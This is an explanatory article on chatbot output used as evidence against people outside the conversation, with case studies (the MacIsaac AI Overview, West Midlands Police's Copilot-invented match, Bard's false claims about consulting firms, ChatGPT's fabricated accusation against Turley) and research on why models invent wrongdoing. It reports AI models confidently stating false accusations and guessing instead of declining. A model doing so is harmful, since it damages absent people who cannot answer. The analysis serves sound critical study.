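# Chatbot claims used as evidence against people who are not in the conversation

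## What does it mean to use a chatbot's claim as evidence against someone?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are programs that answer questions in ordinary prose. Each runs on a language model, which learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to generate new text. People often ask chatbots about other people, such as whether a student cheated, who the man in a video is, whether a partner is lying, or whether a musician has a criminal record. Some of them act on the answer. A professor in Texas accused his class of cheating after asking ChatGPT whether it had written their essays, and a British police force's report on visiting fans included a football match that came from a chatbot's output and never took place. In these cases, people use the chatbot's output as evidence, in the everyday sense of a reason to believe something about a person and to treat that person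 accordingly.

One of the clearer cases involves Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Nova Scotia. In December 2025 a First Nation north of Halifax confronted him with an AI Overview, the AI-generated summary that Google shows above its search results, and cancelled his upcoming concert. MacIsaac told a reporter that the summary falsely described him as convicted of sexual assault, internet luring and other offences, and as listed on the national sex offender registry (Lethbridge Herald, 2025). The material came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. Google and the First Nation both apologised. MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million in February 2026 but ended the suit on 29 July (Powless, 2026, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*).

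### The person who is not there

The situation has three parties: the person who asks, the chatbot (with the company that runs it), and the person or organisation the claim is about, here called the absent party. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader term, "AI subject", for anyone an AI system affects, including users. In *AI Gossip*, the philosophers Krueger and Osler (2025) find the same arrangement in gossip, which needs a speaker, a hearer and an absent subject, though they don't think chatbots have motives or awareness. The comparison mainly helps to show who is harmed. A user who believes a chatbot's advice to eat rocks is the first to suffer, but if the user believes its claim that a job applicant once embezzled money, the applicant suffers.

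The person who reads an ordinary chatbot error is usually the one it could harm, so they have some reason to check it. When the claim is used as evidence against someone outside the conversation, that outsider is the one who could be harmed and the one who knows whether it is true. MacIsaac knew at once that he had no convictions, but someone else had done the search.

The absent party may never find out that a chatbot's claim was used against them. Krueger and Osler discuss Kevin Roose, a New York Times technology reporter who published an unsettling exchange with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Other companies' chatbots later produced hostile descriptions of him, one of which ended "I hate Kevin Roose". He learned of this because friends and readers sent him screenshots. A job applicant would get no such warning if an employer asked a chatbot about them and quietly dropped the application.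 Krueger and Osler worry about a "soft" blacklist of this kind, which its victims cannot see. Even someone who hears of the claim has no obvious place to reply to it. The conversation is in another person's account, and because chatbots can answer the same question differently for different users, the absent party may ask it and get a harmless answer.

The person a chatbot's claim is about has not accepted any warning that it may be wrong. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users outside the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, are an agreement between the user and the company. They include a disclaimer and a notice that output may be wrong, and they require the user to check output before using or sharing it. They also forbid using ChatGPT's output about someone to make decisions that have legal or material consequences for that person, such as decisions about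 education, employment, housing or credit. A teacher who fails a student based on ChatGPT's output about them therefore breaks the terms. The student, who is not part of that agreement, depends on the teacher to have read and followed the rule.

Nobody knows how often this happens. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, coded 499 publicly reported incidents and found that most of them harmed people or groups who had not used the system. This is limited evidence about chatbot claims, because the most common cause was malicious use, with 198 incidents, many of them deepfakes. Only 56 involved false output presented as fact, which was the leading source of harm to users themselves. However, incident databases rely on public reports, and people who never learn of a claim about them cannot report it. Allmendinger and colleagues compared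 1,901 incidents with the securities filings of the companies that had provided or deployed the AI, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them.

### What a statement can rest on

A *model assertion* is a statement of fact in a chatbot's output, whatever its basis. Suppose the assertion is that a local accountant was convicted of fraud. It may come from news reports of the trial in the model's training data, but the user sees no link or date and cannot tell whether an appeal court later overturned the conviction.

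The system may instead have used *retrieval*, which means fetching web pages or documents at the time of the question and answering from them. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, note that retrieval reduces false output compared with a model working alone, but that its value depends heavily on the quality, coverage and timeliness of the sources. If the only page about the accountant is an angry forum post, the answer will be based on that post. The user can open the page and judge it, which is an advantage for the absent person.

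The chatbot's claim may also rest on material the user provided, such as emails, an essay or the user's own story. The chatbot then interprets that material but adds no new information about the accountant.

Finally, the claim may be based on no information about this accountant, only on patterns in how people write about accountants and fraud. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. They also asked three popular chatbots, without web search, for the title of his doctoral dissertation, and none gave the right title or year. In both tests, the wrong answers were specific and looked just like correct ones.

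A false statement that a model produces as if it were fact is usually called a *hallucination*. Kalai and colleagues call these "plausible falsehoods", and their analysis covers systems both with and without retrieval. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, distinguishes output that contradicts the material given to the model from output that the material neither supports nor refutes. Someone who pastes in a witness statement and gets a summary that reverses who hit whom can find the error by rereading the statement. But if the summary adds an earlier assault that the statement never mentions, rereading shows only that the claim isn't in the statement, and the user needs an outside record to find out whether the assault happened.

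A guess can also be correct. If a model with no information about the accountant generates "convicted of fraud", and the accountant does have that conviction, the statement is not a hallucination, but it gives the user no more reason to believe it than a false statement would.

In *conflation*, true facts about one person or company become attached to another, often one with a similar name. This is what happened to MacIsaac. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) had language models write biographies for 500 names from Wikipedia, each shared by 4.6 people on average. The models wrote each biography from five retrieved passages, with citations. One model's biography of "Dick Hanley" combined the birth date of a swimmer with the death date of a man from American football. Another biography, of "John Hemming", combined facts about three different men. It scored 100% when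 Chiang and Lee checked each fact separately against Wikipedia, but 71% when they required all the facts to be true of the same man.

The models in that experiment are several generations old, so its error rates are out of date, but MacIsaac's case shows the same fault in a Google product at the end of 2025. Conflating two people is a problem for the absent person because a casual check doesn't catch it. The links work and the pages do describe a conviction, so the user has to check whether they are about the same person.

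### Four kinds of claim

People ask chatbots for several different kinds of judgement about others, and a chatbot that is good at one kind may be useless at another.

Some claims are **recalled facts about a person** or company, such as whether a man has a criminal record or a company has lost a lawsuit. The answer usually exists in some record, and the typical errors are hallucination and conflation. Developers now test for these errors. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes attempts to get the open Apertus models to produce invented lawsuits and half-right biographies of private individuals. The models refused in the vast majority of attempts. When they did answer, they added disclaimers or gave too little detail for a reader to connect the text with a real person. Results varied a great deal between languages and between names, so a good average is rather weak evidence about the risk to any particular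 person.

When someone asks a chatbot whether a chatbot wrote an essay, it may have no relevant fact to recall, because the essay carries no label and the model ordinarily has no access to what it wrote for other users. It still answers yes or no. Li and colleagues counted seven incidents, out of 499, in which it was unclear whether anyone had used generative AI at all, a category that includes false accusations of dishonesty.

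People may ask a chatbot to identify someone from an image or an event, such as the man in a video or whoever was behind that morning's attack. A stranger in a photograph will resemble somebody else, and early reports of an event may name the wrong people. The typical error is to pick a real person who fits but is innocent.

A chatbot's claim may be a judgement of a dispute, such as whether the user's partner is lying or their landlord was in the wrong. *TrustMI* (2026), a study of how assistants trust their users, distinguishes requests that have consequences for a specific other person when the assistant has only the user's account. Its examples include a complaint to the landlord about a neighbour and a letter in a deposit dispute that relies on the user's description of the property's condition. In these cases the chatbot can do harm without hallucinating. It can reason correctly from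 everything the user wrote and still be wrong about the neighbour because the user left out the neighbour's side of the story.

### How much an accusation should change a belief

Evidence for a claim is anything that should make the claim seem more likely. The standard measure of its strength is the *likelihood ratio*, which here means how many times more often the chatbot makes an accusation when the accusation is true than when it is false.

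Likelihood ratio = (share of the guilty it accuses) ÷ (share of the innocent it accuses)

To use it, one multiplies the odds of guilt before the accusation by the ratio, which gives the odds afterwards.

Suppose a teacher has 1,000 essays and good reason to think that 10% of the students cheated. The teacher pastes each essay into a chatbot that flags 60% of the cheaters' essays and 50% of the other students' essays (these figures are invented). The ratio of these two rates is 60 ÷ 50, or 1.2.

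| | Cheated | Did not cheat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accused | 60 | 450 | 510 |
| Not accused | 40 | 450 | 490 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 510 students whom the chatbot accuses, 60 cheated, which is about 12%. The accusation therefore raises the teacher's suspicion of an accused student only from 10% to about 12%, or from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 1.2 to 9. A teacher who punished everyone on the list would punish 450 innocent students and 60 guilty ones.

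Catching most of the cheats doesn't make the chatbot's accusations good evidence, because a chatbot that accused everyone would catch all of them. Its ratio would be 1, so an accusation would leave the teacher's suspicion at exactly 10%. Stories such as "it was right about the last student who confessed" also leave out how often the chatbot accuses students who did nothing.

A useful accusation would need a much higher ratio. Starting from a suspicion of 10%, a ratio of 9 makes guilt as likely as innocence, and a ratio of 81 raises the probability of guilt to 90%. A chatbot that accused 81% of the guilty and 1% of the innocent would have a ratio of 81. Asking the weak chatbot repeatedly would not make up for its low ratio. Ten accusations, each with a ratio of 1.2, would raise the suspicion from 10% to about 41% only if each answer erred independently of the others, and the same model reading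 the same essay is likely to repeat a mistake for the same reason.

The ratio also depends on the type of question, even for the same chatbot. A system with retrieval might have a high ratio when asked whether a well-known politician has a conviction, and a ratio close to 1 when asked who wrote an essay. Confident wording and vivid detail strengthen the evidence only if they appear more often in true accusations than in false ones.

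### Leads and proof

Weak evidence can still be useful, depending on how someone uses it. A *lead* is a reason to investigate further, while *proof*, as used here, is a reason to act against the person. Police forces have had to make this distinction for facial recognition, which can also name the wrong person. The NYPD, New York City's police department, states that a match does not establish probable cause for an arrest, but "serves as a lead for additional investigative steps". The ACLU of Minnesota quotes the International Association of Chiefs of Police, which calls a match "a strong clue, and nothing more". It also quotes a 2019 Detroit police policy under which a match is not a positive identification.

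Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics* describes a Washington Post investigation that found US police regularly make arrests on a facial recognition match alone. It also uncovered two previously unreported wrongful arrests. The officers did this despite a legal requirement to have corroborating evidence. A concert promoter or a suspicious spouse using a chatbot has no such requirement, and usually no one reviews their decision.

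In practice, a chatbot's statement is only a lead if the case would stand without it. If a search turns up a court record with the right name and date of birth, the record is the evidence and the chatbot only helped to find it. In MacIsaac's case, treating the summary as a lead would have meant opening the articles behind it and checking whether they were about the fiddler, which would not have harmed him. A misconduct hearing is also a way to investigate, but it is a serious burden on the student, and a ratio of 1.2 is hardly a reason to summon one student over another. In a dispute, the obvious next step is to ask the other person what happened.

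## What has happened when people acted on such claims?

A few cases are documented well enough to trace a chatbot's claim from the original question to the decision and its aftermath. The most thoroughly documented case concerns a football match in Birmingham, because a police inspectorate, a committee of MPs and a police watchdog have all looked into it.

### West Midlands Police and the match that never took place

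When the Birmingham club Aston Villa played Israel's Maccabi Tel Aviv in the Europa League on 6 November 2025, Maccabi's supporters could not attend. On 16 October the city's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of council officers, police and others, had advised Aston Villa to give them no tickets, as West Midlands Police wanted. The force based much of its case on the disorder in Amsterdam a year earlier, when Maccabi played Ajax there.

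According to a letter to MPs from Craig Guildford (2026), then the force's chief constable, its intelligence manager used Microsoft Copilot on 5 September to find out when Maccabi had last played in the UK. The search produced a match against the London club West Ham United that never took place. The manager emailed the result that day to the silver commander, the officer responsible for the plan for policing the upcoming match, who noted it in the plan. On 17 September the manager repeated it at a meeting of senior officers. The same day, an ethics panel asked the force how it would handle access to Copilot and whether officers would get training. An assistant chief constable replied that a policy already existed and that training every officer would probably be very expensive, The JC reported.

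The match then appeared in a written report that the force gave the advisory group for a meeting on 24 October. Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, wrote to the Home Secretary, the minister responsible for policing, on 14 January 2026. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026) listed the match first among eight inaccuracies in that report.

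| Claim in the police report | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in the UK against West Ham, on 9 November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch police response took 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders gave a figure of 1,200 |
| Over 200 of the travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | A conflation of several sources |
| 500–600 fans intentionally targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted Muslim and pro-Palestinian individuals, but not residential communities |
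| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police knew of one flag; official reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One report of an assault on one driver, and damage to other taxis |
| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi supporter went into a canal, and members of a pro-Palestinian group had apparently thrown him in |
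| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

Copilot is the known source of the West Ham claim. At least one other claim looks like a human mix-up, since the Dutch commanders told the inspectors they had mentioned 5,000 officers in reference to a different match, in Paris. The river claim is worse than an exaggeration because it describes the victim of an attack as a group of attackers.

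### Did the chatbot cause the ban?

Press accounts often imply that the AI error led to the decision to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans. The headline of Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* puts the error "behind" the decision. Jacques (2026) goes further in *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* and writes that the inspectorate found the chief constable had compiled the AI material himself, but Cooke made no such finding.

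The West Ham claim seems unlikely to have caused the ban. The advisory group settled its advice on 16 October, eight days before it received the report that mentioned the match. Cooke reviewed recordings of the two spoken briefings that the police gave before the decision, and found no material inaccuracy apart from one officer's remark about how many Palestinian flags had burned. The sentence about West Ham also contains no accusation against anyone, only the claim that Maccabi played in London.

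However, there is also evidence that AI played a part before the decision. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the report of the MPs who questioned the force, draws on confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. Some of this material was in a letter of 10 October from the gold commander, the officer in overall charge, to the chair of the advisory group. The chair had asked for a "slightly more clear rationale" because the proposal to exclude the fans had been challenged. The commander replied that attackers had thrown people into the river, and that the disorder had been organised and had targeted Muslim communities. The committee did not specify which of the letter's statements came from Copilot, but the group had the letter six days before it gave its advice. This is better evidence that AI influenced the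 ban than the West Ham match is.

The report of 24 October also mattered, although it came after the group's original advice. Ministers had objected to the ban, and the group was meeting again for what its chair called "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". An accurate report might have led the group to change its mind. The Independent Office for Police Conduct, the watchdog for police misconduct in England and Wales, says the report "underpinned" the ban (IOPC (2026)). That description fits the decision to stick to the advice better than it fits the original advice.

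The Amsterdam match itself seems to have influenced the police most. The force first planned for away fans to attend, but changed its position after a video call with Dutch commanders on 1 October and after reading official Dutch reports. Nobody recorded the call, and the officer who attended threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email. There were also real dangers unrelated to Copilot. The Home Affairs Committee cites intelligence, which the force rated as high-confidence, that some people in Birmingham were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match. The police were already inclined to recommend the ban and would probably have done so without Copilot, which added false material to their case.

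Cooke attributes the force's errors to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out or favour information that fits what one already believes. The police spoke to their Dutch counterparts but apparently not to any other force that had handled Maccabi's more recent European matches. The Home Secretary told Parliament that games in Greece, Ukraine and Denmark had gone more peacefully (Westminster Brief). The force also consulted Birmingham's Jewish community only after recommending the ban, and the Home Affairs Committee thought this had cut it off from people who might have challenged its view of the fans. Neither Cooke nor the committee found evidence that antisemitism had motivated the decision.

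### How the error came out

Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, told the committee on 1 December that the West Ham match had never happened. West Ham had played Olympiacos of Greece on the supposed date of the match. According to the transcript quoted in Commsrisk's *When Hallucinogenic AI Costs You Your Job*, Guildford blamed "social media scraping" at the same session and answered "No, not at all" when an MP suggested an AI search. On 6 January he told the committee "We do not use AI" and said that staff had found the match through Google.

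By then someone inside the force had told Cooke's inspectors in an interview, though not Guildford, that the match came from a Copilot search, and had called it "an AI hallucination". Guildford says he found out on 9 January. He wrote to the Home Affairs Committee on 12 January to correct his evidence and apologise. The committee accepted that he had not meant to mislead it, but criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" in not finding out between the two hearings. It had also seen evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised.

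The Home Secretary said she had no confidence in Guildford, who retired in January. The JC reported that his temporary successor suspended the force's use of Copilot. In August 2026 the IOPC announced that it was investigating Guildford, three serving officers and a member of staff. It saw indications that Guildford, one of the officers and the staff member may have committed gross misconduct. They allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC has not decided whether any of them has a case to answer.

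The inspectorate's final report came out in September. It repeats the account of the Copilot search and recommends new guidance on AI in police intelligence work, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). Chief constables would have to set up quality checks for any intelligence product made with AI. Members of safety advisory groups should declare when they have used AI tools, and a person should always verify the output. A person doing so would have caught the West Ham match, since a fixture list is enough to disprove it. They might have missed the problems with the claims about Amsterdam, because checking those meant reading several Dutch reports with an open mind.

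### Google Bard and the Australian Senate

In 2023, four accounting academics sent a submission to an Australian Senate inquiry into the conduct of the big consulting firms. One of them, James Guthrie of Macquarie University, had used Google's chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini, to research the submission. Bard produced case studies of wrongdoing that the academics presented to the senators as fact.

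Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, listed the false claims. According to the submission, KPMG had taken part in a "7-Eleven wage theft scandal" that led several partners to resign, and had audited the Commonwealth Bank during a financial planning scandal. Deloitte supposedly had its own financial planning scandal involving the bank NAB, was being sued by the liquidators of Probuild, a collapsed construction company, and had audited the café chain Patisserie Valerie.

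Some of these claims resembled true facts. Deloitte was Probuild's administrator, the firm that takes charge of an insolvent company, but not its auditor. A reader who half-remembered Deloitte's name from news of Probuild's collapse could easily have taken that memory as confirmation.

Deloitte found the errors because it knew which companies it had audited. Its general counsel wrote to the Senate committee, denied the claims one by one and asked how the committee would correct the record. Guthrie took the blame and apologised, writing that AI can generate "authoritative-sounding output that can be incorrect, incomplete or biased". His co-authors attributed the errors to his use of Bard in a revised submission. The matter seems to have ended there, without any decision against the firms.

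The firms could not sue the academics for defamation over the submission, because *parliamentary privilege* legally protects what people say or submit in the course of Parliament's work. It exists so that witnesses can tell a committee about misconduct without fear of being sued by the people they accuse, and it protects mistaken accusations as well as accurate ones. The firms' practical remedy was to write to the committee and ask for a correction, as Deloitte did. That works tolerably well for a company with a general counsel and a public accusation to answer, but it would be much less useful to a private person who was mentioned in one paragraph of a long submission and never heard about it.

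Privilege covers the submission but not Bard's answer to Guthrie, so a claim against Google would have been a separate matter. The firms would have faced other difficulties with that claim, such as showing that an answer to one professor had done them much harm. Most of the potential damage came from the submission, which they could not sue over.

The academics named Bard as a source in their original submission, which is roughly the declaration that the British inspectorate now wants from members of safety advisory groups. This disclosure made the cause of the errors easy to establish afterwards, but it did not keep the claims out of a parliamentary inquiry.

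### Ashley MacIsaac's concert

Ashley MacIsaac says a First Nation cancelled his concert because of an AI Overview, and the First Nation's later apology to him supports his account.

A person who types a musician's name into Google may get a claim generated by a language model without consulting a chatbot or asking for an AI answer. Guildford's questioners in Parliament raised this possibility when they asked whether the "Google search" behind the West Ham match had really been Google's AI summary. Someone can sincerely say they only googled a person and still have relied on a language model.

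An organiser might understandably act quickly on such a summary. According to The Canadian Press' *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit* (2026), the convictions it falsely attributed to him included internet luring involving a child and assault causing bodily harm. For an organiser, hosting a dangerous man after doubting a warning would be a terrible mistake, much worse than losing one concert to a false warning. But the harm from a wrongful cancellation falls mostly on the performer. The organiser's risk might justify a pause, even on weak evidence, while someone checks the claim, but it doesn't justify skipping the check.

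Powless reported that MacIsaac filed a C$1.5 million suit against Google in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice. A notice of discontinuance withdrew the claim in July, before any court had tested its allegations about the summary's contents or made a ruling. The case therefore leaves open whether Google is liable in Canada for an AI Overview's statements about a person.

### What incident databases can and cannot show

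All these accused parties had unusual means of making themselves heard. Government ministers took up the Maccabi fans' cause, Deloitte has lawyers on its staff, and MacIsaac is a musician well known enough to get a reporter's attention. Other cases have surfaced in similar ways. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, says it lost contracts over an AI Overview, and people online accused men named Steve Grove of being someone in a video. Teachers have accused students of cheating based on a chatbot's output. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) reports that the IOPC is investigating a senior Derbyshire officer over the alleged use of Copilot to make decisions in criminal cases. If the allegation is true, the absent parties would include suspects and victims, who would have had no way of knowing that Copilot was used.

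Incident databases are public catalogues of AI failures that rely mostly on news reports. An entry can establish that a kind of harm happens and show at which step someone could have stopped it. If the entries are accurate, they also give a minimum count of such incidents. The 499 incidents that Li and colleagues coded are useful for these purposes.

To estimate the total from such a minimum, we would need to know what share of cases become public, and nobody does. Made-up figures show how much the estimate depends on that share. If half of all wrongly accused people learned of the chatbot's claim, and a tenth of those got into the news, each recorded case would represent 20 cases. If the shares were one in fifty and one in a hundred, it would represent 5,000. A rising count is also hard to interpret, because more people use chatbots every year and journalists have become more interested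 in what goes wrong.

Even a complete database of wrongful accusations would not show how far to trust a chatbot. In the example of the teacher with 1,000 essays, the database would include the 450 innocent students the chatbot accused, but not the 60 cheats it caught, the 40 it missed or the 450 innocent students it cleared. The likelihood ratio depends on all four numbers, so measuring it requires testing the chatbot on cases where the truth is already known.

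AI's involvement can also be hard to detect. Anyone who catalogued the West Ham error in December 2025 using Guildford's evidence would have attributed it to faulty social media research. Correcting that explanation took an inspection with about 200 documents and 20 interviews, and at least one interviewee willing to contradict the chief constable. Nobody carries out such an inspection when a landlord turns down a tenant after asking a chatbot about them.

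### What the cases have in common

The false claims were easy to believe because they drew mostly on real events and people. West Ham did play a foreign club on the date in the police report, Probuild did collapse, and a man called MacIsaac did have convictions. The people who relied on these claims probably did not realize they had skipped a check, because much of what they read was familiar or looked properly sourced.

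In each case, too, the people best placed to correct the claim heard about it late. Deloitte could have ruled out most of the Senate allegations by checking its own client list. A call to the police in London would have exposed the mistake about the supposed West Ham match, and Lord Mann told MPs he would have expected a proper intelligence report to involve such a call. The corrections came from outsiders or the accused, after the claim had reached a decision-maker.

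Prior suspicion is clearest in Birmingham, where two inquiries found confirmation bias. The Australian academics were writing for an inquiry into the conduct of the firms in Bard's stories, so they were looking for accounts of misconduct. The First Nation, however, is not known to have suspected MacIsaac of anything before it saw the summary, so an alarming enough claim can apparently lead people to act without prior suspicion.

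A police force with good reason to worry about a group of fans should start from higher odds of wrongdoing before it weighs an accusation. But if the force also uses that suspicion to decide which claims to check, it counts the suspicion twice. West Midlands Police let damaging claims about the fans through without properly validating them, even where it had better information. For example, the force had assessed the official Dutch reports, which confirm that the person in the canal was a Maccabi supporter.

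## Why do chatbots invent wrongdoing by real people?

A chatbot can generate a false accusation without anyone intending it. The cause is often how developers train language models, though a leading question or a bad web search can make the problem worse.

Training has two main stages. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. In *post-training*, developers turn this *base model* into a chatbot that follows instructions and declines some requests. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that pretraining causes models to make false statements and that the usual tests then reward them for guessing.

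### Facts that appear only once

Their argument about pretraining compares generating true statements with judging whether a given statement is true. Any base model can double as a judge if someone sets a cut-off and counts a statement as true whenever the model gives it a higher probability than that. The judge's test is an equal mix of true statements and random false ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that, apart from some correction terms that are usually small,

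Rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of misjudged statements

A model that can't reliably tell whether statements of some kind are true will also generate false statements of that kind. Models judge spelling well because it follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so a model that never saw someone's birthday in training has no way to work it out.

A method from Alan Turing can be used to estimate how many such facts are missing from the training data. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds in a wood, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. In the same way, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The model may well remember the facts it saw once, but their number indicates how many it never saw. *Calibrated Language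 Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives an earlier version of this result. The newer paper also covers questions put to the model and answers of "I don't know".

Chatbots are most likely to be wrong about private people. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears in many documents, but an ordinary person's may appear once, in an obituary, or not at all. Similarly, only one newspaper may have covered a local accountant's court case, and it may not have reported the appeal.

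The argument works less well for a yes-or-no question, such as whether the accountant has a conviction. The exact formula subtracts 2 divided by the number of possible wrong answers. This takes off about half a percentage point when there are 364 wrong birthdays, but 200 percentage points when there is only one wrong answer, which leaves no guarantee of any errors. A model with no information could also answer "no" every time and usually be right, since most accountants have no conviction. Rare facts therefore better explain why the details of an invented crime are wrong than why a chatbot alleges a crime at all. Some allegations arise more simply, when a model repeats false claims from its training data.

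Researchers disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable, largely because they define it differently. Cossio presents a proof that every computable language model will hallucinate on some questions, whatever its design or training. The proof counts any output other than the one correct answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could avoid all errors by looking up a fixed set of answers, using a calculator for sums and otherwise answering "I don't know". Since that answer doesn't accuse anyone, the proof doesn't show that chatbots must invent accusations.

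### Why a chatbot guesses

Missing facts would do little harm if a chatbot declined to answer whenever it had no information. But Kalai and colleagues point out that the standard tests of language models, called *benchmarks*, discourage declining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined marked each answer right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know".

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model with a chance *p* of being right earns *p* points on average by guessing and none by answering "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right raises its expected score, as it would for a student taking a multiple-choice exam without negative marking. A developer who picks the highest-scoring version of a model will therefore tend to pick one that guesses.

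Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9 points. A model that is 90% likely to be right gains 0.9 points on average from its right answers and loses 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 from its wrong ones, so it does no better by answering than by declining.

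| Chance of being right | Average score with no penalty | With a penalty of 1 (*t* = 0.5) | With a penalty of 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

A threshold of 0.9 seems reasonable for a birthday but low for a criminal conviction, since it lets a model make an accusation with nearly a one in ten chance of being false. A threshold of 0.99 would mean a penalty of 99 points. Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm, but consider it impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users. They would rather state a somewhat arbitrary threshold in the instructions. That would reduce guessing in general, but it wouldn't make a model more careful about a stranger's criminal record than about a film's release date.

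This argument about incentives doesn't establish how much of the guessing comes from benchmarks, and developers can penalise errors in their own training. However, a model that guesses more sometimes also gets more answers right. In its September 2026 *system card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, the document that describes a model's tests, Anthropic reports that the model declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 when neither can search the web. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower than Mythos 5's, but a benchmark that counted only right answers would rank it higher.

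Penalties also work only if a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a graph showing that the confidence of the base version of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and they note that post-training can disturb this match. Anthropic still found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026, confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. A user who reads such an answer about a neighbour sees no sign that the model was unsure.

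### Familiar names

Chatbots often decline to answer questions about people they have no information on, and researchers have found part of the mechanism. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied small open models from Google and Meta. They used sparse autoencoders, tools that separate a model's internal activity into distinct patterns, or *features*. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and unknown if it got them all wrong.

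Some features were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. In one of Google's models, "Michael Jordan" activated a "known" feature, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated an "unknown" one.

Ferrando and colleagues then changed the strength of these features while the model answered 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the smallest model refused almost every question. It also refused a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature made refusals slightly less common. In one example, the model invented facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had declined to describe without this change. The effects were weaker in the larger models, but the experiment shows that these features help cause refusals and invented answers.

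Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that can lead it to invent facts about a person. By default, a group of internal features makes the model decline to answer, but features that respond to familiar names suppress that group. The model therefore answers a question about Michael Jordan but declines one about "Michael Batkin", an unknown name. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, the model quite consistently claimed that Batkin played chess.

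The mechanism can also misfire without any interference. Claude may recognise a name but have no other information about the person. If the familiar name still suppresses the default refusal, the model generates a plausible answer. It can therefore answer a question about someone's criminal record because it recognises their name, even though that is poor evidence that it has the information.

This suggests that a slightly known person may sometimes be at more risk than a completely unknown one. A councillor or minor academic may appear in enough documents for a model to recognise the name, but too few for it to learn much else. A dentist named Michael Jordan may have a similar problem, because the name is familiar to the model even though the dentist is not. Neither study tested this. Ferrando and colleagues used athletes and places rather than private people, and Anthropic says its method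 captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. Both studies used models that are now at least two years old.

### Questions that expect a culprit

In 2023 Eugene Volokh, a law professor at UCLA, asked ChatGPT whether sexual harassment by professors had been a problem at American law schools. He added, "please include at least five examples, together with quotes from relevant newspaper articles" (quoted in Turley, 2023). The fourth example was Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University. According to ChatGPT, a former student had accused Turley of making sexually suggestive comments and trying to touch her on a law school trip to Alaska. It cited a quotation from a Washington Post article dated 21 March 2018.

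The article ChatGPT cited does not exist. Turley has never taught at Georgetown University, where ChatGPT placed him, or taken students to Alaska, and no student has accused him of harassment. He told Fox News that three of the five stories were clearly false (Fox News' *AI falsely accuses professor of sexual harassment, highlighting disinformation dangers*).

Volokh's question presupposes that ChatGPT can supply at least five cases with quotations, not that Turley did anything wrong. If a model can recall only two cases, it has to decline part of the task or make up the rest. Asking for quotations makes this worse, because an invented case then needs an invented source. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the technology, compares this sort of output to Mad Libs, a game in which players fill the gaps in a story with words of the right type (Marcus, in *Why DO large language models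 hallucinate?*). The gaps in Volokh's list were a professor, a law school, an incident and a newspaper, and the answer about Turley filled each one plausibly.

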